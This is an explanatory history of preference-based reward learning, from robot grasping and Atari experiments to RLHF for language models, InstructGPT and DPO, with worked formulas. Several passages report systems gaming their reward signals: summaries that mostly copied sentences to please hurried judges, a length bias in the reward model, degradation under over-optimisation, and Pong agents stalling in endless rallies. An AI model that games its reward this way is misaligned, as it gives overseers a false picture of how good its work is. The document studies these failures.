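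The test involved one expert trainer, so it doesn't show how well COACH works for other people. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, later found that COACH can settle on suboptimal behaviour even when the feedback follows the advantage function exactly. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges.

Changing standards should affect comparisons less, because a person who has become harder to please will apply the stricter standard to both clips. Comparisons cancel out an examiner's generosity for the same reason.

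### Rating only the uncertain grasps

Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014), in *Active Reward Learning*, accept that people judge better by comparing, but object that a comparison provides only one bit of information. They cite a review by the psychologist George Miller, who found that people can convey 1.6 to 3.9 bits when judging something that varies in one way, enough to distinguish 3 to 15 levels. A rating can also show that one grasp is much better than another, though people's ratings are noisy.

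Their program fits the ratings with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a reward for each new outcome and also estimates how uncertain the prediction is. It assumes that similar outcomes have similar rewards. Before the person has rated anything, the model gives the rewards of two outcomes o and o′ a covariance of

k(o, o′) = θ₀² × exp(−‖o − o′‖² / 2θ₁²)

where θ₀ sets how widely rewards vary and θ₁ how quickly the similarity fades with distance. Two outcomes a distance θ₁ apart have a correlation of 0.61, and at three times that distance it is only 0.01. The prediction is therefore most uncertain for outcomes unlike any the person has rated.

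After each round of attempts, the program picks the most promising outcome so far, such as the one most likely to beat the best rated one. It asks for a rating only if the person has not already rated that outcome and

σ(o) / √β > λ

Here σ(o) is the uncertainty of the prediction, √β is the typical error in the person's ratings, and λ is a threshold. If ratings are typically off by 20 points and λ is 1.5, the program requests a rating only when its uncertainty exceeds 30 points. In a simulated reaching task, raising λ from 1.3 to 1.5 halved the number of requests and moderately reduced performance.

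Daniel and colleagues then used the method to teach a five-fingered robot hand to pick up a small box filled with metal bars. The robot had no camera and no information about the object, so the reward depended only on the forces at its fingertips. In each of three trials, it made 150 attempts and learned a good grasp. The person gave 6 ratings in the first trial, 12 in the second and 27 in the third, when a thumb joint failed and the robot had to find a new way to hold the box.

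With a simple hand-written reward for total fingertip force, the robot also learned to lift the box, but not to keep it upright. It then learned to pick up a pestle without any new ratings, using the reward learned from six ratings in the first trial. These results show that a few ratings can be enough when the reward depends on a few well-chosen measurements. They don't show that ratings are better than comparisons, because Daniel and colleagues did not train the robot with comparisons.

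### Small corrections as comparisons

Someone who cannot demonstrate the best movement may still be able to improve a bad one. In *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (Jain, Wojcik and colleagues, 2013), a two-armed Baxter robot proposes a path for moving an item across a grocery checkout. The user corrects it by clicking the first better path in a ranked list, or by taking hold of the arm and moving one point on the path.

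Either way, the program learns that the user prefers the corrected path, ȳ, to the proposed one, y. The score is a weighted sum of features, and each correction changes the weights by the difference between the two paths:

new w = w + φ(ȳ) − φ(y)

where φ lists a path's features. Suppose that the robot is carrying a knife and the user moves the path from 0.2 to 0.5 metres away from a person, without changing the knife's tilt. The weight on distance rises by 0.3 and the weight on tilt stays the same.

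Joachims, one of the researchers behind this approach, had already turned clicks on search results into comparisons. The researchers point out in their paper that search engine users would struggle to supply the best page for each query but can easily show a preference by clicking. Unlike a searcher, who can only choose among the links on the page, Baxter's user can create the better option.

The corrections only need to be better, on average, than the paths the robot proposed. If each one closes a fraction α of the gap between the proposed path and the best possible path, the average shortfall after T corrections is at most proportional to 1 / (α√T). If each correction closes half as much of the gap, the robot may therefore need four times as many to guarantee the same result. Corrections that make the path worse add another term to this limit.

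Jain and colleagues tested the method on 16 checkout tasks, using paths that an expert had graded from 1 to 5. The method averaged 0.83 over the top three paths on NDCG, the measure used for RankNet. A planner with hand-written rules, such as keeping a vase upright, scored 0.57. A method that treated every correction as the best possible path scored 0.46, because successive corrections contradicted one another.

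Five people outside the project then trained the real robot on ten tasks. On average, they needed about three clicks, two adjustments of the arm and five and a half minutes per task. They adjusted the arm more often on difficult tasks, where a single bad point could spoil a path. Two of the five rated the paths other people had trained higher than their own, so their tastes probably did not differ much.

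Daniel and colleagues note that this method could not directly teach their robot to grasp, because the method needs a model that predicts a movement's effects. Baxter's planner could compute a path's features before the arm moved, but nobody could predict the forces a grasp would produce.

### Questions made to order

Ratings and corrections give more information per answer than comparisons do, but a program can also learn more from comparisons by choosing them well. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to driving. Its method constructs each pair of trajectories from scratch, subject to how a car can move and what other cars are doing, whereas Wilson's method selected clips from policies it already treated as plausible.

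The program tries to learn the weights of a reward function by asking a person to compare pairs of trajectories. Each possible set of weights is a point in a space, and each answer makes the points that imply the opposite answer less likely. The program constructs the pair whose comparison is expected to remove the most volume from this space.

The best question divides the remaining possibilities evenly, as with Wilson's expected belief change. If the person never erred, each such question would remove half the volume, so ten would leave less than a thousandth of it. Like Akrour's 2014 method, this method allows for mistakes by making the weights that an answer contradicts less likely instead of ruling them out.

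In driving simulations, the method found the right reward function faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not construct them. Sadigh and colleagues also proved a limit on how many questions it needs and tested it in a user study. They say they built on label ranking, a branch of machine learning that predicts how to order a set of options.

Researchers can also draw useful questions from a prepared set. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) used 7,000 prepared driving questions. Each showed two trajectories that were optimal under different plausible reward functions, after the researchers had discarded functions that encouraged crashes. The reward weighed seven features, including speed, distance to other cars and position in the lane. By contrast, Christiano and colleagues chose among pairs of existing clips by how much several reward models' predictions differed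 for each pair.

An informative question may be hard to answer. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues object that existing methods choose the questions whose answers the robot is least sure of, without considering how easily a person can answer them. If two trajectories look equally good, the robot cannot predict which one the person will choose, but the person may also be guessing.

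Even well-chosen questions can't teach a reward that the formula can't express. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) had people teach a robot to play mini golf by comparing shots that varied in speed and angle. A weighted sum of speed and angle is always highest at an extreme, so it can't favour a target in the middle. After 15 questions, a Gaussian process with chosen questions made more accurate predictions than a weighted sum with chosen questions or a Gaussian process with random ones. People also rated the robot's final shots higher.

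### Physical robots since 2025

Researchers who train physical robots still worry about how many questions they have to ask. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) reduces the number by starting with a hand-written reward and using comparisons only to learn a correction for what that reward gets wrong. The program then adds the correction to the hand-written reward. If the hand-written reward gives 0.8 to a movement that reaches a cup but knocks over a bottle, a correction of −0.5 would lower the total to 0.3.

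*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes the standard choice between two clips as ambiguous and noisy, and proposes letting people express preferences more freely. It also argues that proximal policy optimisation, a common algorithm for training a policy against a reward model, needs too much experience for a real robot. This algorithm learns from runs of the current policy, whereas the proposed alternatives can reuse older runs.

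*OHP-RL* (2026) instead takes its preferences from a person's interventions while the robot is working. As with Baxter, an intervention counts as evidence that the person preferred something else to what the robot was doing. People give this feedback when the robot needs correcting, so nobody has to compare clips afterwards. The method uses these preferences alongside an ordinary task reward to guide the policy, so people don't have to teach the whole task through their interventions.

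## Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences, 2017

Christiano and colleagues used neural networks for both the policy and the reward model, and hired people to make many of the comparisons. Most earlier work had relied on simple scores and simulated judges. The team trained simulated robots and agents that learned to play Atari games from screen pixels.

### Three processes at once

The method runs three processes at the same time, none of which waits for another to finish. The policy trains against the current reward model, a person compares pairs of one- to two-second clips from the agent's recent runs, and the reward model learns from the comparisons collected so far.

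The policy therefore trains on a reward that keeps changing. The researchers chose algorithms that cope well with this, A2C for the games and TRPO for the robots. With TRPO, they also had to adjust a bonus that encourages varied actions, because a policy that keeps repeating the same behaviour may never try what an updated reward model scores highly.

Requests for comparisons were most frequent at the start of training. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons showed clips of an untrained policy acting at random. The requests then became less frequent but continued throughout training.

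The person can choose either clip, call a tie, or say they cannot compare the two. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the program discards pairs the person could not compare.

The two clips nearly always start from different situations, the case for which Wirth and colleagues knew of no practical algorithm. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this partly by telling judges of the Atari games to ignore how many lives the player had left and which level it had reached, and to consider only what happened in the clip.

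### From one answer to a reward for every moment

The reward model takes what the agent observes and does at one moment and predicts a reward for it. In the games, it looks at the last four screens instead. If R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the predicted rewards over the two clips, then

P(person prefers clip 1) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

This is the Bradley–Terry model, with e^R as the strength of a clip. Clips had 15 to 60 steps in the robot tasks and 25 in the games, but this example uses four. The reward model predicts rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4 for the steps of clip 1, which add up to 2, and 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2 for clip 2, which add up to 1. The formula gives clip 1 a 73 per cent chance of being preferred.

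Christiano and colleagues then assume that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which changes the prediction to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 71 per cent. The loss is the cross-entropy, as in RankNet. If the person picks clip 1, the loss is −ln 0.71, or about 0.35. If they pick clip 2, it is −ln 0.29, or about 1.23. If they call a tie, it is the average of the two. Training adjusts the network to minimize the total loss over the collected answers.

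The 10 per cent adjustment matters most for lopsided pairs. When one clip leads by six units, the plain formula gives it a 99.8 per cent chance of being chosen, but people sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. The adjustment lowers that prediction to 95 per cent, and the loss if the person picks the other clip falls from 6 to 2.95. However large the lead, the loss never exceeds 3, so a single slip can't distort the reward model very much.

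The judge never says which moment decided the choice. Since the formula uses only the sum of the predicted rewards, an answer in favour of clip 1 pushes up the predicted reward of all its moments equally. But the same network scores every clip, so if shots that hit an enemy ship appear mostly in winning clips, their predicted reward keeps rising, while the pushes up and down on an empty stretch of screen roughly cancel out over many comparisons. Using the sum also implies that the judge doesn't care when in the clip a good moment comes.

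Comparisons between clips of equal length cannot fix the zero point of the reward, so the program shifts the predictions to average zero and rescales them to a constant spread. The zero is still arbitrary, and if most rewards came out negative, an agent able to end a run early would do best to finish quickly, whatever the judges wanted. The researchers did remove early endings, but they did so because the agent can learn from an ending that it has failed. They also blacked out the score on the Atari screen, because a network could have read the reward from it.

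### Choosing questions by disagreement

The program trains three reward models and averages their predictions. Each model learns from its own random sample of the answers, and the program sets aside about 37 per cent of the answers to check it. If a model does much worse on the answers set aside than on the ones it trained on, it is memorising its training answers, and the program increases a penalty that keeps the model's weights small.

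The program also uses its several models to choose questions. It draws about ten times as many pairs of clips as it needs, uses each model to predict which clip the person will prefer, and shows the person the pairs on which the predictions vary most. Suppose that three models give clip 1 a 90, 50 and 10 per cent chance of being preferred. The average is 50 per cent, but the predictions differ, so the person's answer will show which of them is wrong. If all three models give 50 per cent, the average is the same, but every model rates the clips as about equally good, and the program leaves that pair out. This partly avoids questions whose answers are hard to predict only because the person would be guessing, a problem that Bıyık and colleagues later raised.

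Christiano and colleagues compare this rule to the one Daniel and colleagues used to decide which grasps a person should rate. They call their own version a crude approximation and say the program should ideally choose questions by the expected value of the information, as APRIL does.

### Robots and Atari games with a hidden reward

The first experiments used tasks that already had a reward function. The researchers hid it from the agent and used it to grade the results. For comparison, they also trained agents on "synthetic feedback" from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward.

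On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward, though training was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic answers, they did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest this is because the reward model also rewards behaviour that usually comes before success, which gives the agent earlier feedback. They say the difference may also come from the scale of the rewards or the bonus for varied actions.

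Depending on the task, a human answer was between half as useful as a synthetic one and about equally useful. These estimates are rough because each human result comes from a single run, which could easily have been a lucky or unlucky one, while the synthetic results average five runs on the robot tasks and three in the games. One of the researchers supplied the human answers for two of the robot tasks, and contractors who did not know the algorithm supplied them for the other six.

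On the Ant task, which involves a four-legged robot, human answers did much better than synthetic ones. People had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this helped it learn to walk. The true reward contained a similar bonus, but it was less useful.

The instructions given to contractors partly explain this result. For the one-legged Hopper, contractors were told to prefer the robot that moved further to the right or, if the two were roughly equal, the one that was higher. This is almost a reward function in words. The robot experiments therefore show that people can convey a known rule by choosing between clips, which is easier than conveying a preference that nobody has written down.

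For the seven Atari games, contractors first played the game for five minutes, and each agent then learned from 5,500 human comparisons. The results varied more than on the robot tasks. On BeamRider and Pong, agents trained on 3,300 synthetic answers matched or came close to agents trained on the true reward. On Seaquest and Qbert, agents trained on synthetic answers got near that level more slowly, and on Space Invaders and Breakout they never did, although they improved a great deal. Human answers usually worked as well as the same number of synthetic answers or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40 per cent fewer synthetic answers.

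In Qbert, where the player hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its blocks, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level. Synthetic answers eventually worked, so the network could evidently learn the game, and the problem probably lay in the human answers. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of Qbert are confusing to watch. Leike and colleagues write in DeepMind's announcement that the method "failed to work at all" in Qbert and Breakout.

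In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human comparisons outscored one trained on the game's real score with A3C, an algorithm closely related to A2C. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so the real score gives it little to learn from. The human judges tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, so the agent could learn from their answers before it managed to overtake. However, DQN reached a similar level using the real score. The human answers made up for a weakness in one algorithm, and the result doesn't show that the game's own score is a bad target.

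Leike and colleagues call the Enduro result superhuman. People seem to be easy to beat at this game, judging by the follow-up study, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). In that study, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues found that their agents did better than the human demonstrator on Enduro in every condition, which they attributed to the demonstrator's relatively poor play.

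Ibarz and colleagues also found that agents learning from synthetic comparisons alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games that need long exploration, even with more comparisons. A judge can only choose among things the agent has done, and an agent that acts at random in these games does almost nothing worth preferring. Demonstrations by a human player helped in these games and in Qbert, where 1,100 synthetic comparisons with demonstrations worked better than 6,800 without.

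### How much people had to watch

Contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average question, and each experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The paper says people gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment. An Atari agent trained for 50 million steps, and the 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips that people compared contain 275,000 steps, or 0.55 per cent of that total. The abstract on the conference's website gives about 0.1 per cent, which seems too low for the Atari experiments.

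The ultimate purpose was to teach behaviour that has no reward function, and for these tasks the researchers made the comparisons themselves. They used 900 comparisons to teach the Hopper to backflip and 800 to teach another robot, the Half-Cheetah, to move forward on one leg. In Enduro, they used about 1,300 to teach an agent to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, though changes in the background disrupted this.

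No score could measure these behaviours, so the evidence is a set of videos. The videos are convincing, but the judges in these tests knew both the aim and the algorithm, so the videos don't show whether contractors could have taught the same behaviours.

### Taking the method apart

The researchers tested which parts of the method mattered by changing one at a time and training new agents on synthetic answers, using 700 answers for each robot task and 5,500 for each game.

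Collecting all the comparisons at the start led to the most striking failure. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which produced extremely long rallies. An untrained agent moving at random loses most points and wins very few, so early clips probably show many lost points and almost no won ones. The reward model would then learn to penalize losing points but not to reward winning them, with no later comparisons to correct it.

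Replacing clips with single frames also seriously hurt performance on the robot tasks, the only ones where the researchers tried it. With longer clips, the reward model learned more per answer but less per frame. Very short clips saved little human time, because people needed a while to understand what they were looking at. The researchers chose clips of one to two seconds to balance these two effects.

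The third change tested the old choice between comparing and rating. The code gave the network each clip's exact total reward instead of which clip was better, and the network learned to predict that total by minimising the squared error. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, even though an exact total contains more information. Christiano and colleagues think this is because the size of the rewards varies so much. If a clip's total reward is 500, predicting 450 adds 2,500 to the squared error, whereas predicting 2 when the total is 1 adds only 1. The network therefore learns mainly to fit the large totals and misses the small differences that an agent needs early in training.

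In the Atari games, the researchers had already reduced each reward to little more than its sign, so this problem did not arise. Results varied by game, and neither comparisons nor totals were consistently better.

Code supplied the numbers in this test, so it doesn't show whether people compare more reliably than they rate. The researchers say they found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, and that this was their main reason for using comparisons, but they report no measurements of it. Benton and Gallacher measured something similar with examiners and found no such advantage for comparisons.

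Random questions sometimes worked better than those chosen by disagreement. Ibarz and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2017 paper, tried choosing by disagreement again. It worked no better than picking clips at random and slowed updates to the reward model, so they dropped it.

### Hundreds of comparisons instead of dozens

The methods that Christiano and colleagues built on needed far fewer answers, though for much simpler tasks.

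| Source | Task | What the judge compared | Answers | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akrour and colleagues | Mountain car | Whole runs | About 15 | Code |
| Wilson and colleagues | Mountain car | Clips of 10 steps | About 50 | Code |
| *Programming by Feedback* | Pole on a cart | Whole runs | 2 | Code |
| *Programming by Feedback* | Bicycle | Whole runs | 15 | Code |
| Christiano and colleagues | Simulated robots | Clips of 1.5 seconds | 700 | People and code |
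| Christiano and colleagues | Atari games | Clips of 1.7 seconds | 5,500 | People and code |

Christiano and colleagues estimated that they collected about 100 times as many comparisons as Akrour's group, using less than ten times as much human time. They estimated that judging a whole run takes roughly ten times as long as judging a short clip. The table supports the estimate of the number of comparisons, since their totals of 700 and 5,500 are 47 and 367 times APRIL's 15. The estimate of human time is harder to check because APRIL used code to judge the runs, so there is no human time to compare with.

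The APRIL paper, from Akrour's group, ends by noting that an expert may like or dislike a run because of a fragment of it, and proposes learning preferences about fragments. But in 2014 the group objected to Wilson's short clips because his method required knowing in advance which starting situations were worth showing.

Christiano and colleagues ask questions much as Wilson did, but they avoid this requirement by cutting clips from the agent's own runs, so every clip starts somewhere the agent has been. A random arrangement of pixels would almost never be a real moment in an Atari game. They also note that Wilson and colleagues assumed a simple target policy and never used real judges. They distinguish their work from TAMER, whose trainers gave ratings and whose tasks the agent could learn orders of magnitude faster.

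The Atari results best support the researchers' claim that scaling was the key contribution. The true rewards on the robot tasks were simple formulas of distances, positions and speeds, and the researchers acknowledge that a simpler reward model would have been enough for those tasks alone. No such formula was available for a screen of pixels, so the network had to learn which features of the image mattered.

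This flexibility requires many answers. The two-answer result for the pole on a cart relied on a utility function with only nine weights, one for each region the researchers had defined in advance. A network that starts without such a description has much more to learn. In the talk *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, Akrour (2024) calls the 2017 system one of the first deep versions of preference-based reinforcement learning and notes its large study with non-experts. He also describes what it gave up to scale. APRIL searched for a new policy to show the expert, whereas the 2017 system asks about clips of the agent's recent behavior. Akrour doubts that these clips are varied enough, or that three networks capture how uncertain the reward is.

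He also thinks that choosing questions by disagreement explores too much when the agent only needs to find good behaviour. As evidence, he cites a 2024 study by Hu and colleagues, in which asking random questions about the agent's most recent behaviour worked better than the other methods tested.

Whether hundreds of answers are too many depends on who gives them. Christiano and colleagues calculated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing, and that five hours of labour at the American minimum wage cost about $36. Since these costs were already similar, they saw little to gain from reducing the number of answers much further. Akrour wants to use the method to help farmers decide when to water and fertilise their crops, with a policy suited to each farmer. Each farmer would have to answer 500 or more questions alone, whereas a company can divide 5,500 among several contractors.

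## Language models trained on human comparisons

A language model predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. It writes by picking a word, adding it to the text and predicting again, so it is a policy whose actions are words. Researchers in machine translation were training such policies on scores for finished sentences at about the time Christiano and colleagues were training robots and game players.

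### From translations to summaries

In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) wanted to train a translation system on readers' ratings, which cost much less than professional translations. Their system translates each sentence once and receives one score. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible twenty-word translations, so learning by trial and error from scratch would be hopeless. They therefore started with a system already trained on nearly 190,000 translated sentences and used the scores only to improve it.

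The ratings came from code that computed BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches one written by a person, and then distorted the score to resemble human judgement. Rounding the scores to six levels did not worsen the results. Adding noise at the level found in real raters reduced the improvement by about 30 per cent. The abstract uses the phrase "reinforcement learning from human feedback" years before it became the usual name, although the experiment had no human judges or reward model.

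Real ratings could be much less useful. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler describe an earlier trial in which 148,000 star ratings from an online shop's users failed to improve its translations of product titles. They suspected that the ratings were unreliable, so they recruited university students to judge 800 translations from German. Sixteen students rated the translations from 1 to 5, and fourteen compared them in 400 pairs.

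The students agreed with one another about equally in both formats, at 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for comparisons on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Adjusting for differences in how students used the rating scale raised agreement on ratings to 0.28. Kreutzer and colleagues then fitted one reward model to the adjusted ratings and another to the comparisons. Training the translation system against the ratings model raised its BLEU score from 27.0 to 28.1, and training it against the comparisons model raised the score to 27.8.

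This fits Benton and Gallacher's findings on essays, where adjusted marks did at least as well as comparisons. But the difference between the two reward models is small, and both also learned from 90,000 translations scored by code. The paper cites Thurstone's 1927 work in psychometrics for the belief that people find comparisons easier, and it takes its method of fitting the Bradley–Terry model from Christiano and colleagues.

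Others applied human judgements to dialogue and summaries. In 2019, Florian Böhm and colleagues fitted a reward function to people's ratings of 2,500 news summaries, as Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues recount in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). People preferred summaries from a system trained on this reward function to summaries from one trained on ROUGE, an automatic measure of overlap with a human-written summary.

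### The penalty for drifting

In the same year, a team at OpenAI that included three of the 2017 researchers applied their method to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*). GPT-2 could already write fluent sentences, and it could lose that ability in training. This problem had not come up with the robots, which started by moving at random and had no skill to lose. When the team trained a language model only to score highly for cheerfulness, it wrote nonsense such as "easily easily easily".

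They prevented this by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for text y in response to prompt x, and π(y|x) and ρ(y|x) are the probabilities that the model in training and the original model would write y. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, which lowers the reward for text that has become more likely than it was under the original model and raises it for text that has become less likely.

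The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its words, so small changes add up. If each of 50 words becomes twice as likely, the logarithm of the text's probability rises by 50 × ln 2, or about 34.7. For summaries of Reddit posts, Ziegler and colleagues set β at 0.03, which makes the penalty for this change about 1.04. They had scaled the reward so that the original model's texts had a standard deviation of 1, so a change this large is worthwhile only if it raises the reward by about one standard deviation.

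The average of the logarithm over the texts that the model in training writes is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so researchers call this the KL penalty. It keeps the model near the kind of text the reward model was trained on and discourages it from writing the same thing every time. In the experiments on style, the penalty was also part of the task, because the judges considered only style and the penalty kept the text coherent. It doesn't correct the reward model's errors, though. If the reward model mistakenly prefers something the original model often writes, the model in training can exploit that error with little penalty.

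Ziegler and colleagues credit the penalty used in RLHF to two papers by Natasha Jaques and colleagues, both outside the work on comparisons. In the 2017 paper, Jaques and colleagues trained a model with rewards based on music theory. In the 2019 paper, they trained one on implicit human preferences in dialogue.

### Summaries that mostly copied

Ziegler and colleagues first asked people to rate texts from 1 to 10, but found the answers hard to use. Two good judges often used the scale differently, and if many scores were 7 or 8, a careless judge could escape notice by always giving one of them. The judges' standards also shifted as the model changed, as they had for the people training a virtual dog. The researchers switched to asking for the best of four texts, which let a judge read the prompt once and consider several answers to it. The reward model predicts that the judge will pick text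 b with probability

P(b) = e^r_b / (e^r₁ + e^r₂ + e^r₃ + e^r₄)

This is Luce's choice rule, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two options. If four texts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the first has a 61 per cent chance of being chosen.

The reward model began as a copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer that produces a single number, so it could build on what GPT-2 had learned about language. The reward models for Atari games had to learn from scratch what mattered on the screen. After 5,000 choices, judges preferred the trained language model's continuations of book passages to the original model's 88 per cent of the time when the goal was cheerfulness and 86 per cent when it was vividness. Using 20,000 choices brought no clear improvement.

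Summarizing was harder. With about 60,000 human choices to train on for each kind of text, the model produced summaries that judges preferred to human-written ones 96 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 84 per cent for news articles. The researchers were suspicious of such large margins and found that the model was mostly copying whole sentences, 71 per cent of the time for Reddit and 98 per cent for news. Using the first three sentences of the text as the summary did slightly better with the judges than the model did.

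Copying did make the summaries more accurate. The researchers found that 26 of 30 Reddit summaries from the copying model were accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained on human-written summaries. The instructions told judges to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and judges in a hurry could check a copied sentence quickly. The reward model learned what the judges chose, but the researchers agreed with the judges less than half the time on which of four texts was best.

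Collecting new judgements during training improved summaries. Judges preferred the resulting model 64 per cent of the time for Reddit and 65 per cent for news over one trained only on choices between the original model's texts. (The paper's introduction gives 71 per cent for Reddit.) But the researchers warned that results varied between training runs, and the constant need for new judgements made it hard to catch careless judges before their choices were used in training. They recommended collecting judgements in batches.

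One failure came from a programming error rather than from the judges. The error reversed the sign of the reward, while the KL penalty still kept the text fluent. Because the instructions told judges to treat sexually explicit text as very bad, the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

### Closer supervision of the judges

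In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues returned to Reddit summaries with the same aim but paid much more attention to the people judging them. They trained the judges, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their choices. The judges then agreed with the researchers on 77 per cent of pairs, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The researchers collected their 64,832 comparisons in batches, as Ziegler and colleagues had advised.

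Both OpenAI teams measured agreement, so *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) overstates its criticism that nobody had evaluated the reliability of comparisons in this line of work. But high agreement on comparisons doesn't show that ratings would have been less reliable, which is what Kreutzer and colleagues had tested.

Judges usually preferred the new models' summaries to the human-written ones on Reddit. They chose the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model 61 per cent of the time, and those of a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries 43 per cent of the time. The models trained on comparisons had learned to write longer summaries, which can cover more. Adjusting for length lowered the rate at which judges preferred their summaries by about 5 percentage points, but the rate for a 6.7-billion-parameter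 version was still about 65 per cent.

The reward model was biased toward longer summaries. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the new version higher only 62.6 per cent of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4 per cent of the time. Optimizing the policy further against an earlier reward model eventually made the summaries worse.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from learning from comparisons and how much from paying for more human labour. The comparisons took thousands of hours to collect, and Stiennon and colleagues could not afford an equivalent set of high-quality summaries to train the imitating model.

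In 2020, the OpenAI team gave a more informative account of where the method came from than the 2017 paper had. They wrote that their approach to reward modelling "was developed in prior work on learning to rank", and among its applications they cited Joachims's research on search clicks. The team therefore regarded search ranking as a source of its reward models by then. This doesn't establish that Christiano and colleagues had search ranking in mind in 2017, but it makes the resemblance between RankNet's loss and a reward model's loss seem less likely to be a coincidence.

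### InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method from summarising to almost anything a customer might type. They started with GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model, and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the models' answers. The researchers used about 13,000 prompts to train GPT-3 on the example answers, 33,000 to train the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

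For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of A, B, C, D implies that A beats B, C and D, B beats C and D, and C beats D. A ranking of K answers gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give six pairs and nine give 36. Hevner had converted rankings of handwriting into pairs in the same way in 1930.

These pairs are not independent evidence. A contractor who misreads answer A will misplace it in every pair it belongs to, and a ranking can never produce a cycle. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together and trained on them one by one, the reward model memorised them. With nine answers, each answer appeared in eight separate updates. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their losses:

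loss = −(average over pairs of ln P(preferred answer wins))

P is the usual Bradley–Terry probability. The reward model now scores each answer once, and a prompt with 36 pairs counts no more than a prompt with 6. The researchers set the scale's zero point at the average score of the contractors' example answers.

The policy wrote one answer, received a score and moved on to an unrelated prompt, so training did not reward it for planning a conversation. Most of the answers people compared came from models trained only on example answers, and some came from later models, so the sixth ingredient, fresh judgements, was present only to a modest degree.

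Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This became the paper's best-known result, but it does not isolate the effect of training on comparisons, because the smaller model had also learned from example answers, while GPT-3 had only learned to predict text from the internet. A fairer test compared InstructGPT with a 175-billion-parameter model trained on the example answers but not on comparisons. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 73 per cent of the time.

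Human preferences also capture only part of a model's quality. On tasks where everything in the answer should come from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. It did not improve significantly on tests of bias, and it got worse at some standard language tests until the researchers mixed in more of GPT-3's original training. Contractors who had not supplied training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had, so it had not simply learned the tastes of a few individuals. However, both groups came from the same hiring services.

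ChatGPT followed later that year. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) trace the development from Ziegler's work, in which people chose among four texts, to general assistants. They complain that outsiders tested the finished chatbots but could seldom examine the reward models, through which the judges' values enter the training.

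### Training without a separate reward model

Reinforcement learning against a reward model takes a lot of computing. Stiennon and colleagues trained a 6.7-billion-parameter model this way on many graphics processors, whose running times added up to about 320 days. In 2023, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons rather than against a reward model.

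It relies on a property of the KL penalty. Suppose that training has found the best possible policy for a prompt. Moving a little probability from one answer to another can then bring no gain, which means that the quantity

r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

must be the same for every answer. If it were larger for one answer, the policy could do better by choosing that answer more often. For any two answers, it follows that

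r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β ln(π(y₁|x) / ρ(y₁|x)) − β ln(π(y₂|x) / ρ(y₂|x))

The Bradley–Terry model needs only this difference. Putting the right-hand side into the logistic curve gives the probability that a person prefers y₁, written entirely in terms of the two language models:

P(y₁ preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β ln(π(y₁|x) / ρ(y₁|x)) − β ln(π(y₂|x) / ρ(y₂|x))))

Training minimises −ln P over the answers that people preferred. Suppose β is 0.5 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the other. The difference is 0.5 × (ln 2 + ln 2), or about 0.69, so the predicted chance of that choice is 67 per cent. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the prediction is 50 per cent.

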